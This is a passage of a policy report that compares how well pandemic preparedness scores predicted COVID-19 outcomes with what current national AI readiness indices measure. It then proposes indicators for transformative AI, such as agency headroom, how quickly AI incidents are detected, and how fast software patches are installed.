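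Part of the explanation is that these countries were better at counting. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) estimated that rich countries reported 75% of their COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021, while countries in sub-Saharan Africa reported 9%. If both groups had had 200 deaths per 100,000 people, official figures would have shown about 149 in the rich countries and 18 in sub-Saharan Africa. Countries with higher preparedness scores also counted more completely than others with the same income, so good surveillance made a country's record look worse.

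### Trust, corruption and infections

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared infections per person and the infection-fatality ratio (the share of infected people who die) across 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. They used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), an American research centre, that try to correct for missing cases and deaths. Because governments can do little about some causes of infection and death, the researchers first adjusted infections for factors such as season, altitude and income, and the fatality ratio for factors such as age, body weight and income. Age alone accounted for about 47% of the variation in the fatality ratio.

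They then tested 28 possible explanations one at a time. Neither the Global Health Security Index nor the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment run by the World Health Organization (WHO), was meaningfully associated with infection or fatality rates, and neither were the index's separate categories. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic scored low on preparedness but still had low infection and fatality rates after the adjustments. Compliance with the Basel principles had been a similarly poor guide to the soundness of banks.

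Countries with more trust and less corruption had fewer infections. Bollyky and colleagues estimate that, if the association is causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least the level in Denmark would have reduced infections worldwide by 12.9%. They estimate a reduction of 40.3% from doing the same with interpersonal trust, measured by how many people agree that "most people can be trusted". Such an effect is plausible because wearing a mask or staying at home mostly protects other people, and someone may be more willing to do it if they expect others to do the same. Among the richer countries, those with more trust also vaccinated a larger share of their people.

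However, the researchers warn that they did not design the study to identify causes. Distrust was closely associated with inequality and corruption, so testing each factor separately can't show which of them mattered. The trust surveys also ran from 2017 to 2021, so some people answered after the pandemic began and may have trusted their government because it handled the pandemic well.

Trust was also unrelated to the fatality ratio. However, *The impact of social cohesion and risk communication on excess mortality*, which covers 213 countries, found fewer excess deaths where people trusted politicians and each other. Interpersonal trust seems the more promising indicator, because its estimated effect was about three times that of trust in politicians and a government can't raise it by censoring bad news about itself.

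### Adjusting deaths for age

In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) studied excess deaths in 183 countries in 2020 and 2021 and reached a more favourable conclusion about the index. Excess deaths, the number above what a country would normally have had, are a good outcome for testing readiness because they don't depend on doctors diagnosing COVID-19 and they largely remove differences in how healthy countries were before the pandemic.

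The researchers divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. A country with 15,000 excess deaths, but 10,000 expected at American rates, has a ratio of 1.5. The index's correlation with excess mortality was weakly positive before this correction for age (0.11, which could be due to chance) and −0.39 after it. Countries with higher scores therefore tended to have fewer deaths for their age structure. The index accounts for about 15% of the variation in the ratio (the square of the correlation). The association remained when the researchers controlled for income.

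They used the 2021 edition of the index, which its makers published during the pandemic, but report nearly identical results with the 2019 edition. The components differed widely:

| Component of the index | Correlation with age-adjusted excess mortality |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| Risk environment (whole category) | −0.59 |
| Capacity of clinics and hospitals | −0.41 |
| Public confidence in government | −0.37 |
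| Emergency preparedness and response planning | −0.27 |
| Exercising response plans | −0.12 |
| Emergency response operation | −0.03 |

The last two correlations are not statistically significant. General capacity therefore predicted deaths better than specific preparations did, although having a plan had some value. The result for exercises is hard to interpret because the index relies on public documents, which may show that a country held an exercise but are a poor guide to how well it went. That result is only weak evidence against surprise exercises in which an outsider scores the performance.

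### Whose estimate of the dead?

The favourable result depends on IHME's estimates of excess deaths. When Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from WHO or The Economist instead, the overall index was no longer associated with mortality. Only the risk environment category was still associated with fewer deaths.

Many poor countries don't register most deaths, so all three groups use statistical models to estimate the missing deaths. For countries scoring below 40 on the index, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times WHO's. Estimates of excess deaths worldwide by the end of 2021 range from 12 to 22 million, according to *Mortality risk during the COVID-19 pandemic is shaped by human development*.

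An invented example shows how this can reverse the verdict on an index without any change in the countries' institutions. Country A scores 30 and has a young population, while Country B scores 70 and has an old one. A reports 20 deaths per 100,000 people and B reports 180, so the less prepared country seems to have done better. Suppose that at American rates A would have had 100 deaths per 100,000 and B 200, and that B's true figure is 200, so its ratio is 1. If one model estimates A's excess deaths at 80 per 100,000, A's ratio is 0.8 and it still did better than B. If another model estimates them at 200, A's ratio is 2 and B did better.

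Ledesma and colleagues prefer IHME's figures because the other two sets follow reported deaths more closely, and reported deaths are far too low in many poor countries. A study in Zambia that tested bodies after death found about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count. This is a fair reason to doubt low estimates, but it doesn't show that IHME's figures are right. If a model assumes that poor or badly governed countries had more deaths, an index that gives those countries low scores will appear to predict deaths.

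The authors also had a stake in the answer, since three of the eight worked for NTI and two, Jessica Bell and Jennifer Nuzzo, had co-written the index's reports. To their credit, they published the unfavorable results, but those results don't justify their conclusion that the analysis "confirms" the expected benefit of preparedness.

### Why two studies of the same deaths disagree

Bollyky and colleagues also used IHME's estimates, so the data source doesn't explain why their conclusion was so different. One possible reason is that they studied infections and the fatality ratio separately. Deaths per person equal infections per person multiplied by the fatality ratio, so a better-prepared country with 10% fewer infections and a 10% lower fatality ratio has 19% fewer deaths (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). A study of deaths might detect that difference even when separate studies of infections and fatality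 find no clear effect.

Excess deaths also include people who died because the pandemic disrupted other care, and a well-run health system may prevent some of those deaths without stopping the virus.

How the studies handled income may matter too. Bollyky and colleagues first removed the variation associated with income, then tested institutions on what was left. Because rich countries tend to have more effective governments, this method attributes to income any variation it shares with government effectiveness. Ledesma and colleagues avoided this problem by putting income and each component into the same regression. That may be why government effectiveness was one of their strongest predictors, while Bollyky and colleagues found no significant link.

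Both studies may therefore have described their data correctly. Bollyky and colleagues found that the index did little to predict who would be infected or how likely they were to die, while Ledesma and colleagues found that, on one set of estimates, higher scores were associated with fewer deaths overall.

### Re-analyses since 2024

Later studies have not settled the dispute over the index. In a 2024 study of missing data, Ledesma and colleagues found that, after correcting for undercounting, a 10% higher score was associated with about 9% fewer infections in the first 300 days. But the correction again came from IHME, and several of the researchers had worked on the 2023 study.

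Brown and colleagues used WHO's estimates for 2020, before vaccines were widely available. They had data on 162 countries, far too few to test dozens of possible explanations reliably in one regression. They therefore used Bayesian model averaging, which estimates many regressions with different combinations of variables and gives more weight to those that fit the data well without being too complex. The rule of law was among the strongest predictors of low mortality. The Global Health Security Index was also a strong predictor, but higher scores were associated with higher mortality. In the five most probable models, a score ten points higher was associated with roughly 0.25 more excess deaths per 1,000 people, other things being equal.

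Brown and colleagues suspect that the countries most at risk had prepared most. Age may also be part of the reason, since countries with high scores tend to have older populations and none of those five models includes median age. The result for the rule of law is easier to believe because it agrees with the findings on risk environment. However, the rule of law did not predict which countries the 2008 financial crisis would hurt, so it doesn't measure readiness for every kind of shock.

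Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided relying on modelled deaths by studying only the 59 countries with complete monthly records. Higher scores were associated with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but there was little association from 2022 to 2024. When they analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, even the early association weakened and was not significant in most years. They conclude that the index mainly reflects the broader capacity that comes with economic development. The objection about wealth therefore seems largely justified here. But splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a real effect harder to detect, and the sample contains few poor countries.

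Geography and strategy mattered as well. In *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025), islands had 65 age-adjusted excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194 in other countries. Barbados (34.9) and Antigua and Barbuda (30.0) scored low on the 2021 index, yet both had fewer deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021. Both kept their borders at least partly open but quarantined arrivals in dedicated facilities. Islands can keep a virus out more easily, which reduces their exposure whatever their capacity. Institutions may still have helped. Among the 19 islands with corruption data, the length of border closures no longer had a significant effect once Boyd and colleagues controlled for corruption, and less corrupt islands had fewer deaths in some versions of the analysis.

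### Average scores and weak points

The index was meant to list what each country had and lacked. Bollyky and colleagues and the index's makers agree that it was never meant to predict how countries would fare. The United States ranked first overall, but in April 2020 the makers pointed out in *The U.S. and COVID-19* that the country's lowest category score was for its health system and that it ranked 175th of 195 countries on access to healthcare. In 2019 it had also ranked only 19th on risk environment, the category that later proved most informative.

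An average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, but an epidemic response may fail because of a single weakness. Suppose that controlling an outbreak takes three steps (detecting it, deciding what to do and getting people to cooperate) and that a country's chance of success at each is independent of the others. A country with chances of 90%, 90% and 20% averages 67% but succeeds at all three only 16% of the time. A country with a 60% chance at every step ranks lower by average but succeeds more often, 22% of the time.

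Better weights would not completely solve this problem, because the weakest point depends on the threat. Access to healthcare, the obvious gap in the United States, had no significant association with mortality across countries in Ledesma and colleagues' 2023 study, but it might matter more in an epidemic of a disease that hospitals can cure. A government can look for its own gaps without a ranking. More than 100 countries have gone through WHO's Joint External Evaluation, which was not meant to compare them, and more than 60 have drawn up national plans to fix what they lacked.

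## What do today's AI readiness scores measure?

The pandemic index faced a severe test within months of its publication, but the many AI readiness scores have had no such test. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which scores countries on how well they could handle the possibility that AI systems have feelings, compares itself with six other major indices. These scores mostly measure how easily a country could adopt AI and give much less weight to what happens afterwards.

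### From telephone lines to a score

The method note for the IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* is unusually open about its ingredients. The index covers 174 economies as of 2023. IMF staff take 29 indicators, a few of which combine several measures, from eight organisations and sort them into four areas:

| Area | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | 10 | Internet users, fixed telephone lines, reliability of the post |
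| Human capital and labour market policies | 11 | Schooling, science graduates, retraining, social protection |
| Innovation and economic integration | 6 | Research spending, credit to the private sector, tariffs |
| Regulation and ethics | 2 | How well the law adapts to digital business; government effectiveness combined with "voice and accountability" |

Each indicator has its own units, so the staff first put them all on a scale from 0 to 1:

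scaled value = (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

Suppose the number of internet users per 100 people ranges from 10 in the lowest country to 100 in the highest. A country with 82 then gets (82 − 10) / (100 − 10) = 0.8. The staff average the scaled values within each area, then average the four areas. A country with 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 in the four areas gets an overall score of 0.65.

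When the IMF released the scores, NDTV reported 0.80 for Singapore, 0.78 for Denmark, 0.49 for India and 0.38 for Bangladesh. Tran gives 0.77 for the United States, 0.70 for France and 0.64 for China.

This method gives some indicators far more weight than others. The number of internet users counts for a fortieth of the total, while a survey question about whether the law adapts well to digital business counts for at least a twelfth. The IMF also combined the data using a statistical method and got equivalent results. This suggests that the choice of weights matters little, but also that most of the indicators rise and fall together, as they would if they all followed national income.

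Only one of the 29 indicators is about AI in particular, and it counts scientific publications and patents in advanced technologies. The regulation and ethics area has no indicators of AI law or AI regulators. Some of the other indicators are odd signs of readiness. Other things being equal, a country loses points when its people give up their landlines. It gains points for more private credit and freer movement of capital, although a lending boom can raise private credit, and both can make a banking crisis more likely.

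The IMF advises using the index to find areas for improvement, not to rank countries, partly because many of the data are opinions from surveys. It also concedes that nobody yet knows what institutions an economy needs to integrate AI. In December 2024 it withdrew the scores of nine economies because it had less than a quarter of the data for one of the areas. The nine included Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

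### Governments and workers

Oxford Insights, a British consulting firm, publishes an index of governments' AI readiness. The latest edition, by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), scores 195 countries on 69 indicators. Its six pillars are policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. Earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services. The new one measures how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public", which includes promoting AI in the wider economy and limiting its harms. The resilience pillar comes closest to measuring readiness to absorb transformative AI, since it covers how a government manages the social and economic strains of widespread AI use and prepares for new threats to safety.

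The United States ranked first again, and China rose from 23rd to 8th. Iida and colleagues think China's true position is higher than 8th, because outsiders can see little of what its government does with AI. But they changed the question and the indicators that same year, so we can't tell from the 15-place rise how much China itself changed.

IMF staff introduced a narrower Skill Readiness Index in January 2026. According to the IMF's *The Race for AI-Ready Workers* (2026), it covers 23 countries, and Ireland, Finland and Denmark lead because they have many technology graduates, high adult literacy and good retraining systems. The staff compare this supply of skills with demand, measured by what employers ask for in job advertisements. Sweden and the Netherlands have strong demand but too few trained workers, while the three leaders now need to create enough skilled jobs. Governments can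 act on this comparison more easily than on a rank, but it is hard to make in poor countries, and skills are only one of the complementary changes that a technology needs.

### How far do the rankings disagree?

Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, compared the IMF and Oxford Insights indices with three others: one from the media company Tortoise that emphasises the AI industry, one from Stanford University that emphasises research, and a general index of digital development from the OECD. The average correlation between pairs of indices was 0.47. Adding two indices of AI governance and responsible AI lowered it to 0.33. Even when six of the indices measured what seemed to be the same thing, innovation and research, the average correlation was only 0.58.

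The disagreement is smaller than these averages suggest. The two broadest indices of readiness, from the IMF and Oxford Insights, had a correlation of 0.93 before Oxford Insights changed its question. Much of the disagreement is with indices built for another purpose, and a country can have excellent AI laboratories and a weak civil service. Indices that cover only a few dozen countries also leave out most of the poorest ones, so they miss the large differences between countries that scores usually agree on.

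Levy Yeyati also reports that rankings vary across the lists by 4 places for the United States, 31 for China and 61 for India. These gaps are partly due to the lists' different lengths. India ranks 72nd of 174 countries on the IMF's list, while Stanford's list has only 36 countries.

Two scores may agree because both follow income, so their agreement doesn't show that either is right. In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) found that three of the IMF index's four areas follow income too closely for a statistical analysis to separate them from it. Levy Yeyati's figures suggest a looser link, with income and a Latin American location together accounting for 43% of the variation in IMF scores. That result may be unreliable, because the data seem to include some countries more than once. According to the notes to one of the paper's comparisons, the Oxford Insights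 index covers 306 countries outside Latin America and the Caribbean, which is more than exist.

Levy Yeyati's other complaint is that governments "invest for the index". Saudi Arabia's national strategy set a goal of ranking among the top 15 countries in AI. Anecdotal evidence also suggests that several Latin American governments published AI strategies, often in English, to be more visible to index compilers, even when they had almost no money to carry them out. This is what Goodhart's law predicts for any score that counts documents.

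### Does regulation explain a good score?

If a country's score largely follows its wealth, the exceptions might be instructive. In the World Bank paper *Beyond the AI Divide*, Mandon (2025) looked for countries that score better on the IMF index than the complexity of their economies would predict. Complexity, meaning how varied and sophisticated a country's exports and research are, accounted for 79% of the variation in scores across 125 countries. Mandon called a country an overperformer if it scored above both the prediction and a threshold for its income group.

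Twenty-four countries scored higher than the complexity of their economies would predict. Ten are rich, including Singapore, Denmark, Australia and the Netherlands. The United States is not on the list because its high score is about what its economy would predict. Rwanda is the only low-income country. Some of the others may be on the list because complexity is an imperfect guide to wealth. Kazakhstan, Norway and Australia earn much of their export income from raw materials, so they are richer than the complexity of their exports suggests, and they can afford the broadband and schools that raise a score.

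Mandon summarised the findings in the World Bank's *AI readiness is a policy choice*, which names regulation and ethics as the top driver of overperformance in every income group and advises governments to start with governance. However, regulation is one of the four parts of the score it is supposed to explain:

score = (infrastructure + human capital + innovation + regulation) / 4

Suppose two countries have equally complex economies and a predicted score of 0.50. Both score 0.5 in every area, except that one scores 0.7 for regulation. That country's overall score is 0.55, which is above the prediction only because of its regulation score. This follows from the arithmetic and would be true even if nobody in either country had ever used AI.

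The main evidence that regulation is important is its share of the overperformers' scores. If all four areas contributed equally, each would account for 25%. Regulation accounts for 30.1% in the low- and lower-middle-income group and 27.9% in the rich group, but 24.5% in the upper-middle-income group, where digital infrastructure accounts for 28.8%. Mandon also finds that overperformers score higher on regulation than other countries with similar economies, but this is to be expected because countries chosen for high total scores will tend to have high component scores.

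Mandon recommends setting up an AI governance body and passing a privacy law, as Rwanda and Ghana have done. These may well be good ideas, but they don't follow from the index. Neither of its two regulation indicators counts such measures, which would raise the score only by improving people's opinion of the government or its laws. To find out whether regulation helps, a researcher needs an outcome from outside the index.

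### Testing the scores against use

AI use is the easiest such outcome to measure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes the number of conversations in each country, and its *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that use per person rises with income. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* uses data from devices running Microsoft software, adjusted for the company's market share and for internet access. By this measure, Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* found that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North were using AI, and that adoption there had grown nearly twice as fast as in the Global South. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025), the technical paper behind these figures, also found that adoption is closely linked to income.

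Anthropic reported that 1% more income per person goes with 0.7% more use of Claude. Strauss (2026) used the same data in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* to argue that this relationship does not hold among middle-income countries. A good readiness score would be most useful in those countries.

Because scores and use both rise with income, a simple correlation between them proves little. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, accounted for income, as a good test should, though they measured exposure to AI and not readiness. They estimated how much of each occupation's work AI could speed up, then averaged this over the jobs that people do in each of 141 countries. The averages ranged from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg. On its own, this measure explained 77% of the variation in Claude use and 61% of the variation in Microsoft's figures.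 Once they included income and the share of white-collar jobs, it explained almost no additional variation.

The Milken Institute's *Examining the Gap Between AI Use and Impact* found that a general score for institutional quality accounts for about 72% of the variation between countries in the share of firms that have moved beyond basic uses of AI. About a fifth of firms had done so in Belgium, Ireland and Britain, compared with a tenth in Greece and Poland. The comparison covers only about 18 countries and has no reported control for income.

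Albous and Anouze (2025), in *From Vision to Validation*, built an index for the public sectors of the Gulf states that accounts for 70% of the variation in AI outcomes. Technical infrastructure and clear instructions from above mattered more than the organisations' own readiness. This suggests that a rich government can quickly introduce AI into unprepared agencies, so rapid adoption is a poor sign of readiness.

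Fan and Nguyen come closest to validating an AI readiness score. They estimated how many hours people saved in each type of Claude conversation, valued those hours at local wages and divided the total by national income. Across 86 countries, the regulation area of the IMF index was the strongest predictor of this ratio, even when they controlled for income, internet access, inequality and the size of the service sector. Income was no longer significant. The regulation scores describe 2023, before the conversations took place in 2025 and 2026.

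The gains were spread across more occupations in countries with higher regulation scores. In Tanzania almost all of them went to the best-paid jobs, while in the United States they were spread more widely. Having English as an official language predicted where this concentration was falling, but regulation scores did not.

Even this result is about use more than benefit. Claude itself estimated the hours saved, and saved hours do not necessarily lead to extra output. The data also cover only one company's consumer service, which is not available in China. The regulation area mostly reflects how well people think a country is governed, so the finding supports the importance of general institutional capacity but provides little evidence about AI rules. It also does not test the index's other three areas.

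### Testing the scores against harm

No published study appears to have tested whether countries with higher AI readiness scores suffer less harm from AI. Companies can track AI use by counting conversations, but hardly anyone measures harm in a way that allows comparison between countries. Gandhi and colleagues found no documented use of AI incident databases by the Australian government. Countries that did record AI incidents would also look worse at first than countries that didn't, as countries with good death records did in the pandemic.

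The contents of the IMF index give little reason to expect a strong result. The index covers social protection and retraining, which could soften the loss of jobs, but no indicator covers how a government finds and corrects wrong decisions. It also has no item on whether people can appeal against decisions made by algorithms, although Levy Yeyati describes it as if it did. Australia and the Netherlands are both on Mandon's list of overperformers, but a failure like Robodebt or the Dutch benefits scandal would not directly affect either country's score today. Those two failures happened before 2023, so they can't be used to test the index.

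### Australia's defences against AI-assisted attacks

Some newer approaches start from what could go wrong. The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, which Gandhi and colleagues tried out on Australia, does not combine its indicators of vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity into a single score, which makes contradictions easier to see. For example, an International Telecommunication Union index put Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, "role-modelling", but only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required cybersecurity practices in 2024.

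The trial set no standard for "adequate", which makes some indicators harder to interpret than others. About 30% of Australian businesses with ten or more employees reported cyber incidents, compared with an OECD average of about 20%. Australian businesses may have poor defences, attract more attackers or notice more attacks. The 15% figure is much easier to interpret, because the government set the requirement and most of its own bodies had not met it. A country's own rules can therefore provide a minimum standard, though not necessarily a sufficient one.

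For biological and chemical attacks, the trial relied heavily on the Global Health Security Index, whose ability to predict deaths from COVID-19 is disputed. Other evidence was thin. In one survey, two of six Queensland hospitals had trained for such an attack in the previous year. For another indicator, the researchers had Claude grade Australia's response plan against a NATO standard and recorded its grade, a B−.

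Gandhi and colleagues suggest that AI developers could use these assessments to decide how strict their safeguards should be in each country. This would be risky for cyberattacks, because the attacker and the victim are often in different countries. If a developer loosened its safeguards in Australia because Australian defences were strong, users there could use the model to attack hospitals in other countries.

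### Two school projects that stalled

A country-level assessment also can't show whether a particular agency could run a particular system. In *Beyond Model Readiness*, Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026) propose a framework for judging this, Institutional Alignment Readiness. They work at the AI research centre of the Philippine education department and base the framework on two school projects that worked technically but stalled before they could expand.

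The first project estimates young children's body measurements from photographs to find those who may need help. The team collected data and built an early model within two months. Getting approval and access to collect data at more schools then took more than six months, and the school calendar limited when anyone could act on the results. The team also needed staff to whom schools could refer children, and a legal basis for sharing health-related data. The system has reached about a dozen schools.

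The second project analyses recordings of children reading aloud for signs that they may have trouble learning. It replaced an earlier project for which the necessary data did not exist. Before allowing wider use, internal reviewers wanted a comparison with existing screening methods, safeguards against stigma, and limits on who could see a child's risk score.

Legara and colleagues group such obstacles into five dimensions: whether the system fits the institution's approvals and daily work, whether suitable data exist, whether qualified people can review and overrule the results, whether there is money after the pilot, and whether the law allows the system. The assessment ends in a decision that the system is not ready, or is ready for internal testing, a limited pilot or broader use, and it gives no total score. A project that lacks trained staff may still go ahead on a small scale, but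 a missing legal basis may stop it altogether.

These dimensions are much like the checks that separated the prepared children's hospitals from the unprepared one. But Legara and colleagues derived them from the same two projects they use as examples, and they don't present the framework as validated. Neither project was rolled out widely, so nobody knows whether holding them back prevented harm or only delayed help for children.

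### Starting from adoption

Many countries are already adopting AI, often piece by piece as agencies buy software that includes it. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) therefore examines readiness during adoption. Its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (July 2026) draws on 26 country assessments from the previous two years to identify which conditions hold adoption back and where countries are becoming dependent on outside suppliers. It does not rank countries or give them total scores. UNDP carried out the assessments partly in response to government requests, so it does not present them as a representative sample.

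Not ranking countries gives them one less reason to invest just to improve their position, but it also makes the findings harder to test because there is no prediction that could turn out wrong. An assessment that begins after adoption can't give early warning to the first countries to adopt AI, although it may help later adopters.

The differences between these approaches matter most when someone has a decision to make. Suppose a minister is considering an AI system to help assess disability benefit claims:

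| Approach | What the minister could learn | What the minister still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| IMF and Oxford Insights indices | How the country compares on infrastructure, skills and governance | Whether the benefits agency could run this system |
| Societal Capacity Assessment Framework | Where the country's defences against AI-assisted attacks are weak | How many claims the system might wrongly refuse |
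| Institutional Alignment Readiness | Which approvals, data, reviewers or funds are missing | How many reviewers would be enough |
| UNDP's country assessments | What problems other governments met once they had adopted AI | How likely those problems are at this agency |

Institutional Alignment Readiness would help this minister most because it is the only one of the four that covers a specific system in a specific agency. It is also the easiest to manipulate, because the team that wants to deploy the system would normally carry out the assessment and could describe two overworked clerks as "human oversight". The minister would need someone outside the team to check how many claims those clerks can review in a day.

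## Which indicators would be worth watching for transformative AI?

Nobody appears to have tested whether existing AI readiness scores predict harm, so a better set of indicators has to rest on evidence from older technologies and on reasoning about how AI differs from them. That evidence suggests that enforcement matters more than written rules, and that organisations do less damage when they look for their own mistakes. It doesn't show that any particular statistic will predict how well a country absorbs AI, so the six indicators below are partly guesses, some better founded than others.

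### What may be different this time

American factories had decades to reorganise around electric motors. AI is developing much faster and may be speeding up. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though it is unsure of the exact figure. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research.

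If the central estimate is right, readiness data now fall behind the models about twice as fast as they used to. The IMF's index describes 2023. Institutions can't easily speed up to match. Before the pandemic, Arizona took six to eight weeks to train someone to judge unemployment claims, according to *Unemployment Insurance*, a 2022 report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO. Under enormous pressure, the state cut this to five weeks. Faster AI development doesn't guarantee that AI will spread faster through the economy, but it leaves less time to prepare if it does. Exposure is also getting harder to judge. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

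AI may also replace the people who make institutions work. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a Brookings Institution study (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), lists court, municipal and licence clerks among the American workers who are highly exposed to AI and would find it hard to get another job. A court that replaced most of its clerks might handle ordinary filings faster but have nobody who could take over when the system failed. In 2020 Michigan's unemployment agency borrowed former staff from other offices to process claims. A government that has automated its clerical work will have fewer such people to borrow. Measures of an agency's capacity should therefore include how much it can do with its AI switched off. No historical study supports this directly, but it follows from what happened when agencies ran short of experienced staff.

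AI can increase an institution's capacity, for instance by finding software flaws so that programmers can fix them, or by answering routine questions. It can also increase its workload, because attackers can use AI to search for the same flaws, and people who can draft an appeal in a minute will probably appeal more often. Whether an institution becomes more or less ready depends on which grows faster, so an indicator has to compare the two.

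### Why a fast agency may still be unready

Imagine an agency that can handle 100 cases a week. If cases arrive at random, take varying amounts of time and go through a single line, the long-run average time from arrival to decision is:

average time in weeks = 1 / (cases the agency can handle each week − cases arriving each week)

The difference in brackets is the agency's headroom. All the figures below are illustrative.

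| Cases arriving each week | Headroom | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 0.05 weeks (about 8 hours) |
| 95 | 5 | 0.2 weeks (about a day and a half) |
| 99 | 1 | 1 week |
| More than 100 | None | No stable average, because the backlog grows without limit |

Good current performance can hide an agency's unreadiness. When arrivals rise from 80 to 95 cases a week, cases still take only a day and a half, and few people would complain. But the agency has lost three quarters of its spare capacity, and six more cases a week would be more than it can handle.

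Headroom also determines how quickly an agency recovers. Suppose an agency that can handle 100 cases a week receives 200 a week for ten weeks, leaving a backlog of 1,000. If arrivals then fall to 80 a week, it clears the backlog in 50 weeks. If they fall to 95, it takes 200 weeks, or nearly four years. These figures are not forecasts, because real agencies hire people, work overtime and skip checks. Still, waiting times in most queues with irregular arrivals rise steeply as the load approaches capacity.

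The best evidence of an agency's spare capacity is how it handled a real surge in demand. Surges are rare, and the next best evidence is an unannounced drill that an outsider designs and scores, although a drill tests only the situation its designer thought of. A plan alone is weaker evidence than either because nobody has had to carry it out.

### Noticing AI incidents

People can't correct a harm until they notice it. A useful indicator would measure the time from the start of a harm to its discovery, and from its discovery to a report reaching someone with the power to act. The historical support comes from individual cases, such as a Pittsburgh hospital that counted its deaths and the British Post Office, which ignored warnings about its Horizon accounting software for years.

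Only 4,276 of the 9,001 AI incident records in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) gave a date for when the harm began, so the delay before detection can't be calculated for most of them. The closest current figures come from *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), which examined 36 publicly documented failures of AI systems. Average detection times ranged from minutes for one type of failure to months for another. In 19 of the failures, no monitoring alert went off, and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. All 36 caused documented harm, so they may not be typical.

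Laws mostly set deadlines for reporting incidents after they are discovered. In California, developers of the most advanced models must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review. Because the deadlines depend on discovery, a developer that never looks for incidents can still meet them. The office is due to start publishing anonymised annual summaries by January 2027, which may provide better data. But the public can't request the reports (CalMatters, 2025), and the law doesn't cover AI that governments use to score people or accuse them of fraud, as in the Dutch benefits scandal.

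Counting incidents is easier than timing them, but the counts are misleading. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the stages an incident must pass before it enters a public database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise that AI caused it, a record must survive and reach a person who reports it, and the report must be found and judged relevant. If, for illustration, half of the incidents reaching each of these six stages passed it, databases would contain about 1.6% of all incidents. If better monitoring then got every incident through the first stage, the count would double with no increase in harm. Changes in press coverage can also change the count, since some databases find incidents by scanning the news, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains.

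Epidemiologists correct for late reports by estimating the usual delay and scaling up recent counts to match, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) applies this method to AI. If databases normally receive 40% of a month's incidents by the end of that month, 20 reports by then imply about 50 incidents. The method can't count incidents that nobody reports. A government could learn more about those by planting known errors among an agency's automated decisions, in a form that harms no one, and timing how long staff take to find them.

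### Fixing known software flaws

One indicator is how quickly organisations install patches, the fixes that software companies release for security flaws. Once a patch is public, attackers can study it to find the flaw, so every organisation that hasn't installed it is at risk. Speed can be measured by the median time from a patch's release to its installation, along with the share of internet-facing systems that still lack it after, say, two weeks. The share matters because attackers look for the slowest organisations. If 1,000 hospitals have a median of three days but 5% take more than two months, 50 hospitals are still exposed two months after the patch's release.

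Outsiders can estimate this by scanning the internet for old versions of software, and an agency can check its own records. There seem to be no figures that allow a fair comparison of whole countries. The data from autumn 2026 instead describe the patching workload and the attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that large suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received patches for more than a thousand flaws in a month. Every organisation has to work out which patches it needs and test them before installing them. A small IT team that had plenty of spare capacity a year ago may now have none.

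British officials said at the time that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The two statements may not refer to exactly the same thing, but they suggest that even a specialist agency can take weeks to recognise a surge.

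Japan's figures show how steep such a rise can be. Companies there must report leaks of personal data within three to five days of discovering them, and the privacy regulator received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June, according to *Double Trouble* (2026). Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) reports 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October, about five times September's daily rate. The figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms. They also exaggerate the number of separate attacks, because one attack on a cloud provider can prompt reports from many of its customers. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but nobody has published a count.

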